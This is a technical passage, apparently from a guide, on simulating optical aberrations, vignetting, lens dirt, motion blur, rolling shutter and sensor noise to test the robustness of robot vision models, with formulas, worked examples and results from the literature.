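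Aberration coefficients in wavelengths do not determine the blur in pixels, which also depends on pixel width. One wavelength of defocus at f/2 spreads green light over about 18 micrometres, which is six pixels on the example camera and three on a sensor with pixels twice as wide. *Does AI Understand Imaging?* (2026) uses coefficients in wavelengths as physical settings, with spherical aberration from 0.1 to 1.5 wavelengths.

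The mix of Zernike coefficients also affects how realistic the simulated blur is. *Towards Universal Computational Aberration Correction in Photographic Cameras* (2026) argues that manufacturable lens designs represent real blur better than random Zernike draws. If the lens's design file is available, ray tracing gives W directly.

### Why a disk or Gaussian of equal width is different

Many robustness tests skip all this. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021), for example, uses one Gaussian kernel to model both poor focus and grease or water on the lens.

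A disk blur 6 pixels wide and a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels have the same variance, the usual measure of how far a blur spreads light. But they affect fine detail differently. For soft-edged stripes that repeat every 3.7 pixels, the Gaussian keeps 4% of the contrast, while the disk keeps 13% but swaps the light and dark stripes. A perception model that relies on fine texture therefore gets quite different input from the two.

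Lee and colleagues measured the effect of such differences on a network that sharpens blurred photographs. They trained one version on kernels from real lens designs and another on Gaussians of matching width. On real photographs, the lens-trained version scored 24.74 decibels and the Gaussian-trained version 22.34, which corresponds to about 70% more squared error for the Gaussian version. The result shows that a network can learn the shape of a kernel as well as its width, although the test was of restoration, not perception.

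### OpticsBench and its successor

For perception models, the main evidence comes from OpticsBench, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023. This benchmark has four kinds of blur (astigmatism, coma, trefoil, and defocus with spherical aberration), each at five severities. To make the severities comparable, they started from the disk blur in a widely used benchmark of image corruptions. They adjusted each Zernike coefficient in steps of 0.1 wavelengths until the new kernel matched the disk in sharpness and gave similar images of two test charts.

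In the 2025 study, models ranked differently under disk blur than under the optical blurs, which suggests that the disk is a poor stand-in. The rank correlation was only about 0.2, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. That probably overstates the disagreement, because it covers the 50 best models, many of which have nearly equal scores. Still, WideResNet101 came second on disk blur at the fourth severity but scored over 5 points below comparable vision transformers on astigmatism.

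The 2025 study also added LensCorruptions, a set of kernels traced through 100 real photographic lens designs at five distances from the image centre. The scores below are accuracy for classification and mean average precision (mAP) for detection, each averaged over several models.

| Task | Clean | OpticsBench | LensCorruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, 100 everyday classes | 81.0 | 48.3 | 67.8 |
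| Classification, flower species | 95.5 | 61.7 | not tested |
| Classification, car models | 88.0 | 35.2 | not tested |
| Object detection | 47.0 | 25.7 | 38.6 |

The LensCorruptions column is the better guide to ordinary cameras. Müller and colleagues describe the OpticsBench kernels as an upper bound that exceeds real blur over a whole image, though a distant pedestrian only tens of pixels tall may be blurred that much. The choice of benchmark can also change which model looks best. A large vision transformer was the most robust classifier on OpticsBench, but several models beat it on LensCorruptions, including a much smaller EfficientNet.

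Detection also depended on position in the frame. The score fell from 46.9 without blur to 40.9 with blur kernels from the lens centre and 35.7 with kernels from near the edge. But the study had to assume a pixel size for each lens, which it derived from the lens's sharpness, and it blurred finished photographs without simulating noise or colour processing. The losses are therefore useful for comparing models but do not predict how a particular camera will affect detection.

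### Training on realistic blur

OpticsAugment, a training method from the same group, blurs each training image with a random optical kernel and blends the result with the original. It raised the average OpticsBench accuracy of a ResNeXt50 classifier by 21.7 points. This comparison favours OpticsAugment, because the other network was trained without data augmentation and the training kernels were of the same kinds as the test kernels. The gain over AugMix, a general-purpose augmentation method, was 11.6 points. For a ResNet50 on the full thousand classes, it was less than one point (41.7% against 40.8%), and accuracy on clean images was about three points lower than with AugMix. The gain was smallest on disk blur, the only shape missing from the training set.

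A network trained on blurred images can do worse on sharp ones. Wolf, Braun and Ulrich (2024), in *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving*, trained a network to label every pixel in road scenes blurred by random defocus and astigmatism of up to one wavelength. It did best on images with about the average blur of its training set, and worse on perfectly sharp ones. The range of blur in training should therefore match that of the cameras in use, and the sharpest camera needs testing as well as the blurriest.

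### Darkening towards the corners

Vignetting, the darkening of an image towards its corners, is a smooth field V that multiplies the light at each pixel:

x'(u) = V(u) · x(u)

In a simple lens, brightness falls with the fourth power of the cosine of the angle from the axis. Brightness relative to the centre is then V = 1/(1 + r²)², where r is the tangent of that angle, as in the distortion formulas. The example camera's corners would receive 29% as much light as the centre. Designers of wide lenses reduce this loss, but parts inside the lens can also block slanting rays, which darkens the corners further and changes the shape of their blur. A polynomial such as V = 1 + v1 r² + v2 r⁴ + v3 r⁶ models the darkening from both causes. To fit it, an analyst can photograph an evenly lit white surface, average many raw frames and divide by the value at the centre.

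Like motion blur, V acts on light, not on display levels. For example, a white wall at 29% of full light has an sRGB level of 148, not 0.29 · 255 = 75. The simulation should also apply V before it adds noise, because a pixel that receives less light has relatively more shot noise.

Where software corrects the shading by brightening the corners, the remaining perturbation is the ratio of the true V to the V the software assumes, plus amplified noise. The correction multiplies the noise by 3.4 in a corner where V is 29%.

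### Dirt and droplets

*Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) divides dirt on the lens into opaque (mud, dust, snow) and translucent (water). According to *Seeing through Unclear Glass* (2025), dirt pressed against the lens dims the picture but leaves some fine detail, while dirt slightly further away gives blurred patches that hide the scene partly or completely. A small speck against the lens dims the picture because light can still pass around it. On the example camera, which has a 1.2-millimetre aperture, a speck half a millimetre wide can block only about 17% of the light from any one point.

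A workable perturbation model needs two smooth maps, m for blur and α for opacity:

x' = (1 − α) · [ (1 − m) · x + m · (G * x) ] + α · b

G is a wide blur kernel, * is convolution, and b is the light that the dirt sends into the lens. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) models water similarly, with a blur in a random direction and a droplet layer of adjustable strength.

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, blurred patches of driving images in the shape of real dirt patterns. A 3D detector's mAP fell from 35.6% to 20.9% when it used only cameras, but only from 68.5% to 65.7% when it also used lidar. Part of the camera-only loss may be an artefact of their formula, which cuts out the dirty patch, blurs it and adds it back. Applied literally to an image of an evenly lit wall, the formula makes pixels just outside the patch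 up to 50% too bright and those just inside up to 50% too dark. Blurring the whole image first and then blending, as in the formula above, leaves the wall unchanged.

Dirt also stays in the same place from frame to frame. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), which tests systems that track a camera's movement, keeps its dark spots fixed. A simulation that draws a new pattern for each frame is probably too easy for any system that combines frames, because whatever is hidden in one frame may be visible in the next.

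### Setting ranges from measurements

Measuring a PSF directly is slow, so the usual measure of a lens is its modulation transfer function (MTF), as *Automatic Estimation of Modulation Transfer Functions* (2018) notes. The MTF gives the fraction of a striped pattern's contrast that the lens preserves at each stripe frequency. It equals the magnitude of the PSF's Fourier transform, scaled to 1 for very broad stripes. MTF50 is the frequency at which half the contrast remains. Most people measure the MTF from photographs of a test chart, which should be raw images because sharpening in the camera raises the measured MTF without improving the lens.

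For a Gaussian, the standard deviation in pixels is 0.187 divided by MTF50 in cycles per pixel. If the sharpest of twenty units of the same camera has an MTF50 of 0.25 in the corner and the softest has 0.15, the matching Gaussians have standard deviations of 0.75 and 1.25 pixels. If the clean test images come from the sharpest unit, they already contain its blur, so the added blur should have a standard deviation between 0 and √(1.25² − 0.75²) = 1.0 pixel. For more realistic blur shapes, the analyst varies the Zernike coefficients instead and keeps the sets whose MTF stays within the measured range, in both directions and at several places in the frame. The MTF alone does not determine the shape, since a comet-shaped blur pointing left has the same MTF curves as one pointing right.

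Summarising the curve with a single number can be misleading. Car makers often specify the contrast at half the finest frequency the sensor can record. Wolf and colleagues found that this number no longer tracked their network's accuracy once aberrations were strong, probably because so little contrast remains at that frequency. The Strehl ratio, which compares the area under the whole curve with that of a perfect lens, did better. In the 2025 study, MTF50 averaged over the frame also correlated strongly with classification accuracy, at 0.86.

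If only one unit is available, simulated manufacturing errors can replace the other nineteen. *Lens Factory* (2015) randomly shifts the parts of a lens design, recomputes the MTF each time and takes the spread as the expected range. How much the errors matter depends on which ones the simulation includes. *The Differentiable Lens* (2022) varied the curvature, thickness and type of the glass and found only a marginal effect on object detection, but it ignored errors in the gaps between elements and assumed that the factory refocuses each unit. *Tolerance-Aware Deep Optics* (2025) added tilted and off-centre elements and found that the PSF changed drastically.

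Alignment and focus therefore deserve the most attention. Müller and colleagues simulated a lens similar to an automotive one and found that moving one element sideways by 10 micrometres added coma and astigmatism away from the centre. On the example camera, a sensor 10 micrometres out of focus turns every point into a disk 1.7 pixels wide. If the camera sits behind a windshield, the glass adds its own aberration pattern, which differs from car to car. Wolf and colleagues report that the windshield's blur used to be narrower than a pixel but now matters for telephoto cameras.

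### Signs of a wrong kernel

A quick check is to run the blur code on a black image with one white pixel. The output should show the PSF, and its values in each colour channel should add up to the original pixel's value. If they add up to only 90% of it, the blur also darkens every image by 10%, and if the sums differ between channels, it adds a tint. The output should also have no negative values, which some methods of shrinking a kernel produce.

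The blur kernel should also be oriented correctly. The "convolution" in most deep-learning libraries omits the kernel flip that mathematical convolution includes. This makes no difference for a disk, but it puts the tail of a comet-shaped blur on the wrong side.

An off-centre kernel shifts the whole image. Some of the original OpticsBench coma kernels were off-centre by more than a pixel, which consistently lowered detection scores because objects no longer lined up with their labelled boxes. Müller and colleagues centred the kernels for the 2025 study.

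Kernel size is easy to get wrong when the software resizes the frame. Shrinking the example camera's frame to 640 by 360 halves every width in pixels, so a kernel measured on the full frame makes the blur twice as wide as it should be if the software applies it after resizing. OpticsBench resizes first so that shrinking does not weaken the blur, and its kernels are therefore sized in network pixels. When the example camera's 720 rows shrink to the benchmark's 256, a kernel 10 pixels wide corresponds to a blur 28 pixels wide on the sensor, far more than a working lens would produce.

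## Modelling motion blur and rolling shutter

Motion blur changes from frame to frame, unlike lens blur, which stays the same whether or not the robot moves. The amount of motion blur depends on how far the image travels across the sensor during the exposure. With a rolling shutter, movement also distorts the shapes of objects in the image.

### The exposure integral

Let x_t be the sharp image that the lens forms at time t, in linear light values. If the exposure starts at t₀ and lasts for τ, the camera outputs

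x' = g( (1/τ) ∫ x_t dt )

where the integral runs from t₀ to t₀ + τ and g is the colour processing that turns light into display values. Chen and Clark (2025), in *Image as an IMU*, write blur this way and approximate the integral by an average of N sharp images:

x' ≈ g( (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_N) / N )

An average does not depend on the order of the images, so a left turn and a right turn at the same speed leave the same blur. A test of straight blurs therefore only needs to cover angles from 0 to 180 degrees.

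The average also makes an object's position ambiguous, since the object was in several places during the exposure. A sensible label is its position halfway through the exposure. If a program starts the smear at the labelled position and extends it to one side, every object shifts by half the smear's length relative to its label, and the evaluation penalises correct boxes. *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (Sayed and Brostow, 2020) compares several remedies for blur from camera movement, and training with labels designed to resolve this ambiguity helped most. Deblurring the image first only partly improved detection.

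### How long the smear is

Suppose that during the exposure the camera turns through small angles θx, θy and θz and moves by tx, ty and tz. A point at depth d that appears X pixels across and Y pixels down from the principal point then moves by

ΔX = (tz X − tx f)/d − θy f (1 + X²/f²) + θx XY/f + θz Y

ΔY = (tz Y − ty f)/d + θx f (1 + Y²/f²) − θy XY/f − θz X

These are the motion-field equations that Chen and Clark use. Two of their terms give the working formulas for a robot on the ground. Turning at an angular speed ω, in radians per second, smears the middle of the image by

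f · ω · τ

and moving sideways at speed v smears an object at depth d by

f · v · τ / d

*Extended Visibility of Autonomous Vehicles via Optimized Cooperative Perception under Imperfect Communication* (2025) gives the second formula for cars, replacing f with the focal length in millimetres divided by the pixel width.

| Movement of the example camera, 10 ms exposure | Smear at the centre (pixels) | Smear at the middle of the right edge (pixels) |
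|---|---|---|
| Turning at 60 degrees a second | 8.4 | 13.7 |
| Moving sideways at 2 m/s, object at 4 m | 4 | 4 |
| Moving sideways at 2 m/s, object at 20 m | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Driving forwards at 2 m/s, object at 4 m | 0 | 3.2 |
| Rolling about the optical axis at 60 degrees a second | 0 | 6.7 |

Rotation is usually the main cause of motion blur, as *Fast Motion Deblurring for Feature Detection and Matching Using Inertial Measurements* (2018) notes, because it blurs distant objects as much as near ones. The formulas for rotation and sideways movement give equal blur at a depth of v/ω, which is 1.9 metres for the speeds in the table, and sideways movement causes more blur at shorter depths. For example, if a robot drives at 2 m/s with a camera pointing down at the floor from 60 centimetres, the image of the floor blurs by 27 pixels in 10 milliseconds. Very short exposures don't always prevent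 blur. In an experiment in *Planar Velocity Estimation for Fast-Moving Mobile Robots Using Event-Based Optical Flow* (2025), a pattern on a disk blurred by 9.1 pixels at the disk's edge in 0.87 milliseconds.

For a moving object, v is its speed relative to the camera. A person walking across the view at 1.5 m/s, 4 metres away, smears by 3 pixels even if the robot stands still. If the robot turns to keep the person centred, the person stays sharp and the wall behind smears instead.

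Resizing scales the smear too: at 320 by 180 pixels, a quarter of the original width, the 8.4-pixel smear is 2.1 pixels long.

### Ways to simulate it

| Method | What it needs | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One straight-line kernel | A length and an angle | Roll, vibration, differences in depth |
| Kernels from a gyroscope path | Gyroscope log, exposure time | Nearby objects when the camera also moves sideways |
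| A warp for each instant | Sharp image, camera path, one depth | Scenes with several depths |
| Averaged high-speed frames | High-speed video | Gaps between frames |
| Averaged rendered frames | A 3D model of the scene | Anything the 3D model lacks |

The straight-line kernel spreads each point evenly along a line. It takes little compute, and the path is often nearly straight over a short exposure. But using one kernel for the whole frame applies the centre's 8.4-pixel smear to the edge, where the true smear during a turn is 13.7 pixels. The mismatch is worse for roll, because the smear then follows circles around the centre. It is horizontal at the top of the frame, vertical at the sides and absent in the middle. *Rank-Aware Quantile Activation for Motion-Robust Crop Segmentation in UAV Imagery* (2026) makes the same objection for drones, where a weed at the edge of the frame smears along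 a different path from a crop row in the centre. Many implementations also accept only odd whole-number kernel lengths, so on the shrunken frame they turn a 2.1-pixel smear into either no blur or a 3-pixel blur.

A gyroscope, which measures turning speed about three axes, gives a separate path for each pixel. *Gyroscope-Aided Motion Deblurring with Deep Networks* (2018) adds up the readings to get the camera's rotation R(t) and maps a point u at the start of the exposure, t₁, to

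u(t) = K R(t) R(t₁)ᵀ K⁻¹ u

where K is the matrix that holds the focal length and principal point. This handles roll and curved paths. It ignores movement from place to place, so *LSD2* (2018), which builds its kernels in the same way, has to assume that the camera doesn't travel or that the scene is far away. For a robot that turns at 60 degrees a second while moving sideways at 2 m/s, "far away" means at least 19 metres if the error is to stay below a tenth of the smear. Few corridors qualify.

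Adding depth turns the rotation into a homography, the mapping between two views of a flat surface. For a surface at distance d with normal n, *Recent Progress in Image Deblurring* (2014) describes a model of the form

H_t = K (R_t + T_t nᵀ / d) K⁻¹

where T_t is the camera's movement up to time t. The program warps the sharp image once for each instant and averages the results. It should use at least one instant per pixel of smear, or the output shows separate faint copies instead of a streak. With the plane set at a wall 20 metres away, a person at 4 metres gets a smear of 0.8 pixels instead of 4. A single photograph also lacks the strip of background that comes into view from behind the person as the camera moves.

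*Gyro-based Neural Single Image Deblurring* (2024) simulates motion blur from ten consecutive gyroscope readings, which cover a twentieth of a second. It interpolates the readings eightfold and warps a sharp image to each resulting orientation. It then pastes in an object that moves in its own direction at its own speed, and blends the images. An analyst can add a walking person in the same way when using any warp-based method.

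Averaging real high-speed frames accounts correctly for depth, hidden background and moving objects without modelling them, provided the frames are close enough together. At 240 frames a second, only two or three frames fall within a 10-millisecond exposure, and the image shifts 3.5 pixels between them during the example turn. Chen and Clark reduce such gaps with a network that generates an intermediate frame between each real pair. *Moment-Reenacting* (2026) avoids them by recording at 500 frames a second, with each frame exposed for the full 2 milliseconds. Its rig also photographs the same street scenes with a global-shutter camera, which exposes all rows at once, and a rolling-shutter camera, both with 18-millisecond exposures. Nine sharp frames fall within each exposure, so an analyst can average them and compare the result with a real blurred photograph of the same moment, a direct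 check that few other datasets allow.

Rendered frames can be as close together as computing power allows. *GS-RealBlur* (2026) renders them from a 3D Gaussian splatting model, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs fitted to photographs. Such a model is normally static and produces blur only from camera movement, so the paper adds patches of real blurred objects from other datasets. *RoMo-GS* (2026) uses the exposure integral to build maps from a moving robot's blurred images. It assumes that the camera travels in a straight line during each exposure and lists curved paths as a limitation.

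Methods that sample the camera's path too coarsely can't model vibration accurately. Suppose the mount shakes the camera from side to side by 0.1 degrees each way, 100 times a second. At the peak turning speed of 63 degrees a second, f · ω · τ gives a smear of 8.8 pixels for a 10-millisecond exposure. The true smear is 2.8 pixels, because the camera swings out and back within the exposure. A gyroscope that takes 200 readings a second may record every peak of this motion or miss the shaking entirely, depending on when the readings fall, and interpolation can't recover the missing motion.

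### Averaging light, not display values

The average belongs inside g. As in the earlier example of the door frame, a half-black, half-white exposure encodes to level 188, not 128. Averaging finished frames can make a test too easy as well as too hard. A black pole 2 pixels wide against a white wall, with a smear of 8 pixels, covers each pixel in the middle of the streak for a quarter of the exposure. Those pixels receive 75% of full light, which sRGB encodes as 225, but averaging display values gives 191. The real pole therefore differs from the wall by only 30 levels and the simulated one by 64, so a detector may find the pole in the test and miss it on the robot. The error reverses for a white line of the same width on a dark floor, where the true level is 137 and the simulated one is 64, which makes the line harder to detect in the test than on the robot.

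*Rethinking Blur Synthesis for Deep Real-World Image Deblurring* (2022) argues that averaging finished frames to simulate blur wrongly treats the camera's processing as linear, and averages raw frames instead. If only finished images are available, blur can be simulated by undoing the sRGB curve, averaging the frames and reapplying the curve. Some error remains because each manufacturer also adds its own tone curve, which this method doesn't undo.

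The sharp frames must keep brightness values above 1 (full white) until after they are averaged, so that bright lights saturate as they do in a real exposure. *Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring* (2022) points out that saturated pixels form distinctive patterns in real blurred images. For example, a lamp 20 times as bright as full white saturates a pixel in a twentieth of the exposure, so a moving lamp that covers each pixel for that long leaves a solid white streak. If each sharp frame clips the lamp to white before averaging, those pixels average to a twentieth of full light, which encodes as level 63 out of 255, and the simulated streak is dark grey. A renderer can easily keep the values above 1, but ordinary video has already clipped them. Noise should also be added after averaging, because averaging many noisy frames removes most of it.

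### The round Gaussian and other shortcuts

Some "motion blur" tests don't simulate motion. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses 17 kinds of disturbance to test robot models that act on camera images and written instructions. Its motion blur is a convolution with a round Gaussian kernel, 5 pixels wide with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, which the paper describes as covering camera shake, defocus and object motion together.

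A Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 1 pixel has the same spread as a straight smear 3.5 pixels long, measured along the smear's path. For soft-edged stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the Gaussian keeps 29% of the contrast in any direction. The smear keeps 15% if the stripes lie across the motion and all of it if they lie along the motion. When a robot turns past a doorway, the sides of the door blur but the top stays sharp, and a model could rely on the sharp edges. The Gaussian softens every edge equally. It also has no parameter for exposure or speed, so an engineer can't use the result to decide how fast the arm may move. The result is better evidence about how the model handles slight defocus than about how it handles motion blur.

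Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *From Perfect to Noisy World Simulation*, tested systems that track a camera and map its surroundings on rendered indoor scenes with Gaussian blur and motion blur. GO-SLAM, using a single colour camera, had an average position error of 3.9 millimetres on clean images, 5.2 with Gaussian blur and 15.1 with motion blur. The blur strengths came from an image-classification benchmark and were not matched for smear width, which partly explains the threefold gap between the two blurs. Still, doing well under Gaussian blur clearly didn't guarantee doing well under motion blur.

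The follow-up benchmark in *Scalable Benchmarking and Robust Learning for Noise-Free Ego-Motion and 3D Reconstruction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates fast movement separately from blur. On a real robot the two occur together, because a camera moving four times as fast travels four times as far between frames and smears each frame four times as much. Testing them separately probably understates the difficulty.

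*PROOF* (2026), a study of walking robots that use a depth camera, takes a different shortcut. Its "motion blur" blends each depth image with earlier ones, using a mixing weight of 0.8. This was the most harmful disturbance in the hardware tests. On stairs, the robot succeeded in three of five trials at 0.5 m/s and two of five at 1 m/s. If the 0.8 applies to the earlier images, the test would measure the effect of delay, because the blend is on average four frames old. At the policy's ten depth images a second, that is 0.4 seconds, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s covers 40 centimetres, more than the 30-centimetre depth of a stair.

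### Rolling shutter

A rolling-shutter sensor gives every row the same exposure time but starts each row slightly later than the one above. If reading the whole frame takes T_r and the frame has H rows, row v starts at

T(v) = T_0 + T_r · v / (H − 1)

and the perturbation model becomes the exposure integral with a separate start time for each row:

x'(u, v) = g( (1/τ) ∫ x_t(u, v) dt ), from t = T(v) to T(v) + τ

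If the example camera turns at 60 degrees a second with a 20-millisecond readout, the image shifts by f · ω · T_r, or 17 pixels, between the top row and the bottom one. A vertical door frame leans by 1.3 degrees. A person 1.75 metres tall and 4 metres away spans 350 rows, about half the frame, and leans by 8 pixels from head to foot. If the camera tilts up or down at the same speed, the picture instead becomes about 2% taller or shorter.

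The skew, f · ω · T_r, does not depend on exposure time. In bright sunlight, a 1-millisecond exposure cuts the blur from 8.4 pixels to less than one and leaves the 17-pixel skew unchanged. Little blur with large skew is therefore common on sunny days, but an analyst who links both effects to a single "motion severity" parameter will miss this combination.

Vibration bends straight lines into waves, an effect called wobble. The 100-hertz shaking from before completes two cycles during the readout, so the door frame shows two full waves, each 360 rows tall and reaching 1.4 pixels to either side. The waves appear only if the exposure is short. A 10-millisecond exposure covers one whole cycle, so every row averages the same set of positions and the image has an even blur instead. A 2-millisecond exposure keeps 94% of the waves' amplitude. Shortening the exposure on a shaking robot therefore reduces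 blur but increases wobble.

*FAST-LIVO-RS* (Zhu, Hong et al., 2026) gives a rule for how finely to sample the camera's path. Between two known orientations a time Δt apart, straight-line interpolation errs by about α · Δt² / 8, where α is the angular acceleration. An angular acceleration of 50 radians per second squared over the example camera's 20-millisecond readout gives an error of 2 pixels. Over the 49.6-millisecond readout of the paper's camera, the same acceleration would give an error of 12 pixels at the same focal length. The paper's method adds up to four extra poses within a frame, placing them closer together when the acceleration is high.

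Simulating a rolling shutter is easier than correcting one. For each output pixel, the row determines the time, the time determines the camera's orientation, and the inverse of the warp from the previous method gives the source position in the sharp image. Labels are harder to move because when the camera sees a point depends on the row where the point lands, and that row depends on the time. Zhu and colleagues solve this by guessing a row, projecting the point with that row's pose, and repeating with the new row, up to five times. *GyroFlow+* (2023) groups the rows into bands and assigns each band one rotation, which suits estimating motion between frames. In a simulated image, bands 5 milliseconds apart would put 4-pixel steps into the door frame, so the rotation should change smoothly from row to row.

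Zhu and colleagues also provide unusually clear evidence of how the skew affects odometry, the estimation of a robot's own movement. They made six recordings with a lidar, a motion sensor and two synchronised cameras, one with a global shutter and one with a rolling shutter. They ran an existing method that assumes a global shutter on the images from both cameras, and their own method, which models when each image row is captured, on the rolling-shutter images.

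| Recording | Global-shutter camera (m) | Rolling shutter, row times ignored (m) | Rolling shutter, row times modelled (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor 1 | 0.03 | 186.51 | 0.02 |
| Outdoor 2 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Outdoor 3 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Indoor | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Motion capture 1 | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| Motion capture 2 | 0.041 | 0.153 | 0.041 |

The first four rows give the drift by the end of the recording, and the last two give the typical error along the way. Ignoring the row times added at most 2 centimetres of error in three of the six recordings and 8 to 11 centimetres in two others. In the first outdoor recording, the lidar had too little geometry to work with for long stretches, so the method depended on the camera and lost track of its position. The 186-metre figure should not be read as a precise measurement, since the same method drifted 705 metres on that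 recording's full-resolution images. On four recordings from GrandTour, a dataset of legged robots, the two methods differed by at most 2.3 centimetres, and the one that ignores row times was slightly better on two of them.

Wobble harmed even a method that modelled the skew. In a recording with deliberate, vigorous shaking, the full method drifted 5 centimetres, while a version with only one straight segment per frame drifted 2.31 metres.

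There is much less evidence for detectors. A lean of 1.3 degrees probably matters little to a network trained on images from tilted cameras. The timing may matter more, because the bottom of the frame is captured 20 milliseconds after the top. At this turn rate, the camera turns 1.2 degrees in that time, which corresponds to 21 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres. A system that matches camera boxes to lidar points has to allow for this offset.

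### From logs to a parameter range

An engineer can measure everything in these formulas on the robot. The camera driver usually reports each frame's exposure time and start time, and phones also provide the readout time. Where the readout time is missing, the engineer can measure it with a flashing light, which produces bright and dark bands in a rolling-shutter frame. If the light flashes 500 times a second and the bands repeat every 72 rows, then 72 rows take 2 milliseconds to read and 720 rows take 20. The exposure has to be shorter than one flash cycle for the bands to show clearly. Zhu and colleagues used this kind of procedure at the exact resolution, frame rate and cropping of their experiments, because all three can change the result.

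The rest comes from driving the robot normally and logging its speed and gyroscope readings, ideally with 1,000 or more readings a second from the gyroscope. For each frame, the analyst subtracts the gyroscope's reading at standstill, adds up the rotation over the exposure and converts the path to pixels. A test of average performance can draw directly from the resulting set of real blur paths, and their extremes suggest a range for a worst-case search. To check the predicted paths, the analyst can photograph a small lamp while the robot turns. The lamp's streak should match the predicted path in length and shape. *Gyroscope-Aided Motion Deblurring with Deep Networks* compares its blur kernels with light streaks in this way.

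Exposure time and turning speed should stay paired as they were logged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot's log shows it turning at up to 90 degrees a second in a bright hall with 2-millisecond exposures, and at up to 60 in a dark corridor with 10-millisecond exposures. The longest smear in the log is 8.4 pixels. Combining the highest speed with the longest exposure gives 12.6 pixels, which the robot never produced. For a worst-case analysis, however, the log alone is weak grounds for excluding that combination, since the robot may later turn faster in the corridor. A speed limit in the controller or a cap on automatic exposure is much better grounds. Without a cap, the exposure could reach the full 33.3 milliseconds between frames, and the smear at 60 degrees a second would be 28 pixels.

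*Event-Aided Sharp Radiance Field Reconstruction for Fast-Flying Drones* (2026) recorded handheld data at speeds from 0.8 to 1.8 m/s, with exposures of 10, 30 and 50 milliseconds. If the example camera moved sideways at those speeds, an object 2 metres away would smear by 3 to 22 pixels with exposures of 10 to 30 milliseconds.

The direction of blur depends on the robot. A wheeled robot's images blur mostly sideways when it turns. On a four-legged robot, *OneOcc* (2025) found that the gait blurred distant objects and tree lines mainly vertically. Its network's vertical correction grew as the body shook harder, while the horizontal correction stayed small. If a test sampled blur angles uniformly, many of its samples would be blurs that this robot rarely produces. For a humanoid, *KILVO* (2026) reports that the impact of each step often degraded images even with a global shutter, and that the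 system had to cap exposure, which made it more sensitive to poor light.

### Measured effects of real blur

*LOVON* (2025) tested a detector on a legged robot that follows a named object. While the robot was running, the detector missed the visible target in many frames. The system therefore measures each frame's sharpness by its Laplacian variance, which is high when neighbouring pixels differ strongly, and replaces frames below a threshold with the last good one. This raised the share of usable frames by 25%, though the repeated frames probably account for part of the gain. The camera runs at 15 frames a second, so a repeated frame is at least 67 milliseconds out of date. If the example camera turns at 60 degrees a second, the target moves 56 pixels in that time.

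Sharpness filters of this kind also confuse blur with plain surfaces. For *BOCCHI*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 633 real photographs of blurred moving subjects and marked the blurred area by hand, which on average covers 22% of the picture. The average brightness gradient in the blurred areas was 29.6, but a quarter of the gradients in sharp areas were below about 20, because sky and bare walls have little texture. A robot may therefore discard sharp frames of a white wall and keep frames in which a person is blurred against a detailed background.

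Chen and Clark tested camera motion estimation on four handheld videos with severe real blur, using the phone's gyroscope to measure the true turning speed. COLMAP, a standard program for recovering camera positions, failed on all four with its usual image features. DROID-SLAM, a learned tracker, had average errors of 4.4, 3.8 and 4.1 radians per second about the three axes. Predicting no rotation would have given errors of 4.8, 3.2 and 4.7, which equal the typical turning speeds. The movement was extreme. At 4.8 radians (275 degrees) per second, a 10-millisecond exposure would smear the example camera's image by 39 pixels. The videos show that these trackers can fail completely, but not how they behave at 8 pixels of blur.

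Chen and Clark's network estimates motion from the blur in a single frame, with errors of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.8 radians per second. So blur destroys detail but preserves information about motion, and a model trained to use that information can do well on frames where other models fail.

Speed has a similar effect on trackers of handheld objects. In *Event-based Motion & Appearance Fusion for 6D Object Pose Tracking* (2026), methods that use ordinary colour and depth frames were more accurate at normal speeds, when little blur was visible. They lost accuracy in fast sequences, where one of the best of them was matched by a method that uses an event camera, which reports brightness changes at each pixel instead of taking frames. Accuracy was measured only on synthetic sequences, as the real ones allowed only a visual check.

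Robot arms may be very sensitive to motion blur, but the best available test used artificial blur. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) added it to both live camera streams of a real arm controlled by π0.5. The arm succeeded in 1 of 20 attempts with a box and 2 of 20 with a cup. When a network restored the images first, it succeeded in 19 and 16. At a stronger blur setting without restoration, the arm moved but the gripper never opened by more than a millimetre, so it never attempted a grasp. The blur settings are strengths on a scale, not exposure times, and the restoring network identified the type of synthetic disturbance correctly almost every time. Real blur mixes with noise and varies across the frame, so the restoration may work less well on it.

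Some tasks tolerate far more blur. *Long Exposure Localization in Darkness Using Consumer Cameras* (2025) matched video frames to known places along a route, and the matching still worked with simulated exposures of up to 10 seconds. The matches fell further behind the true position as the exposure grew, which is expected because each image averages the scene over the exposure. Recognising a place from a sequence of images requires only the coarse pattern of light and dark, whereas grasping requires the position of an edge. Engineers therefore can't apply a blur limit measured for one task to another task on the same robot.

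## Modelling sensor noise

Sensor noise varies randomly from frame to frame, whereas distortion and blur repeat exactly if the scene, lens and movement stay the same. Two frames of an empty corridor, taken a moment apart by a stationary camera, differ at nearly every pixel. A perturbation model for noise therefore has to include a probability distribution, whose parameters depend on the sensor, the gain setting and the temperature.

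### From photons to raw values

EMVA (2021), the European Machine Vision Association, sets out the usual model in its standard 1288 for measuring cameras. A pixel turns a fraction η of the photons that hit it into electrons, and heat adds a few more. An amplifier and a converter then turn the electrons into a whole number, in units of DN (digital numbers). The gain K is the number of DN per electron. The camera also adds a constant, the black level B, so that noise in dark areas can lower a value as well as raise it. The raw value is

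y = clip( round( B + K · (n + r) ) )

n ~ Poisson(η · p + d · τ), r ~ Normal(0, σ²)

where p is the average number of photons, d the dark current (heat-generated electrons per second), τ the exposure time and σ the read noise in electrons. Clipping keeps y within the range of the converter.

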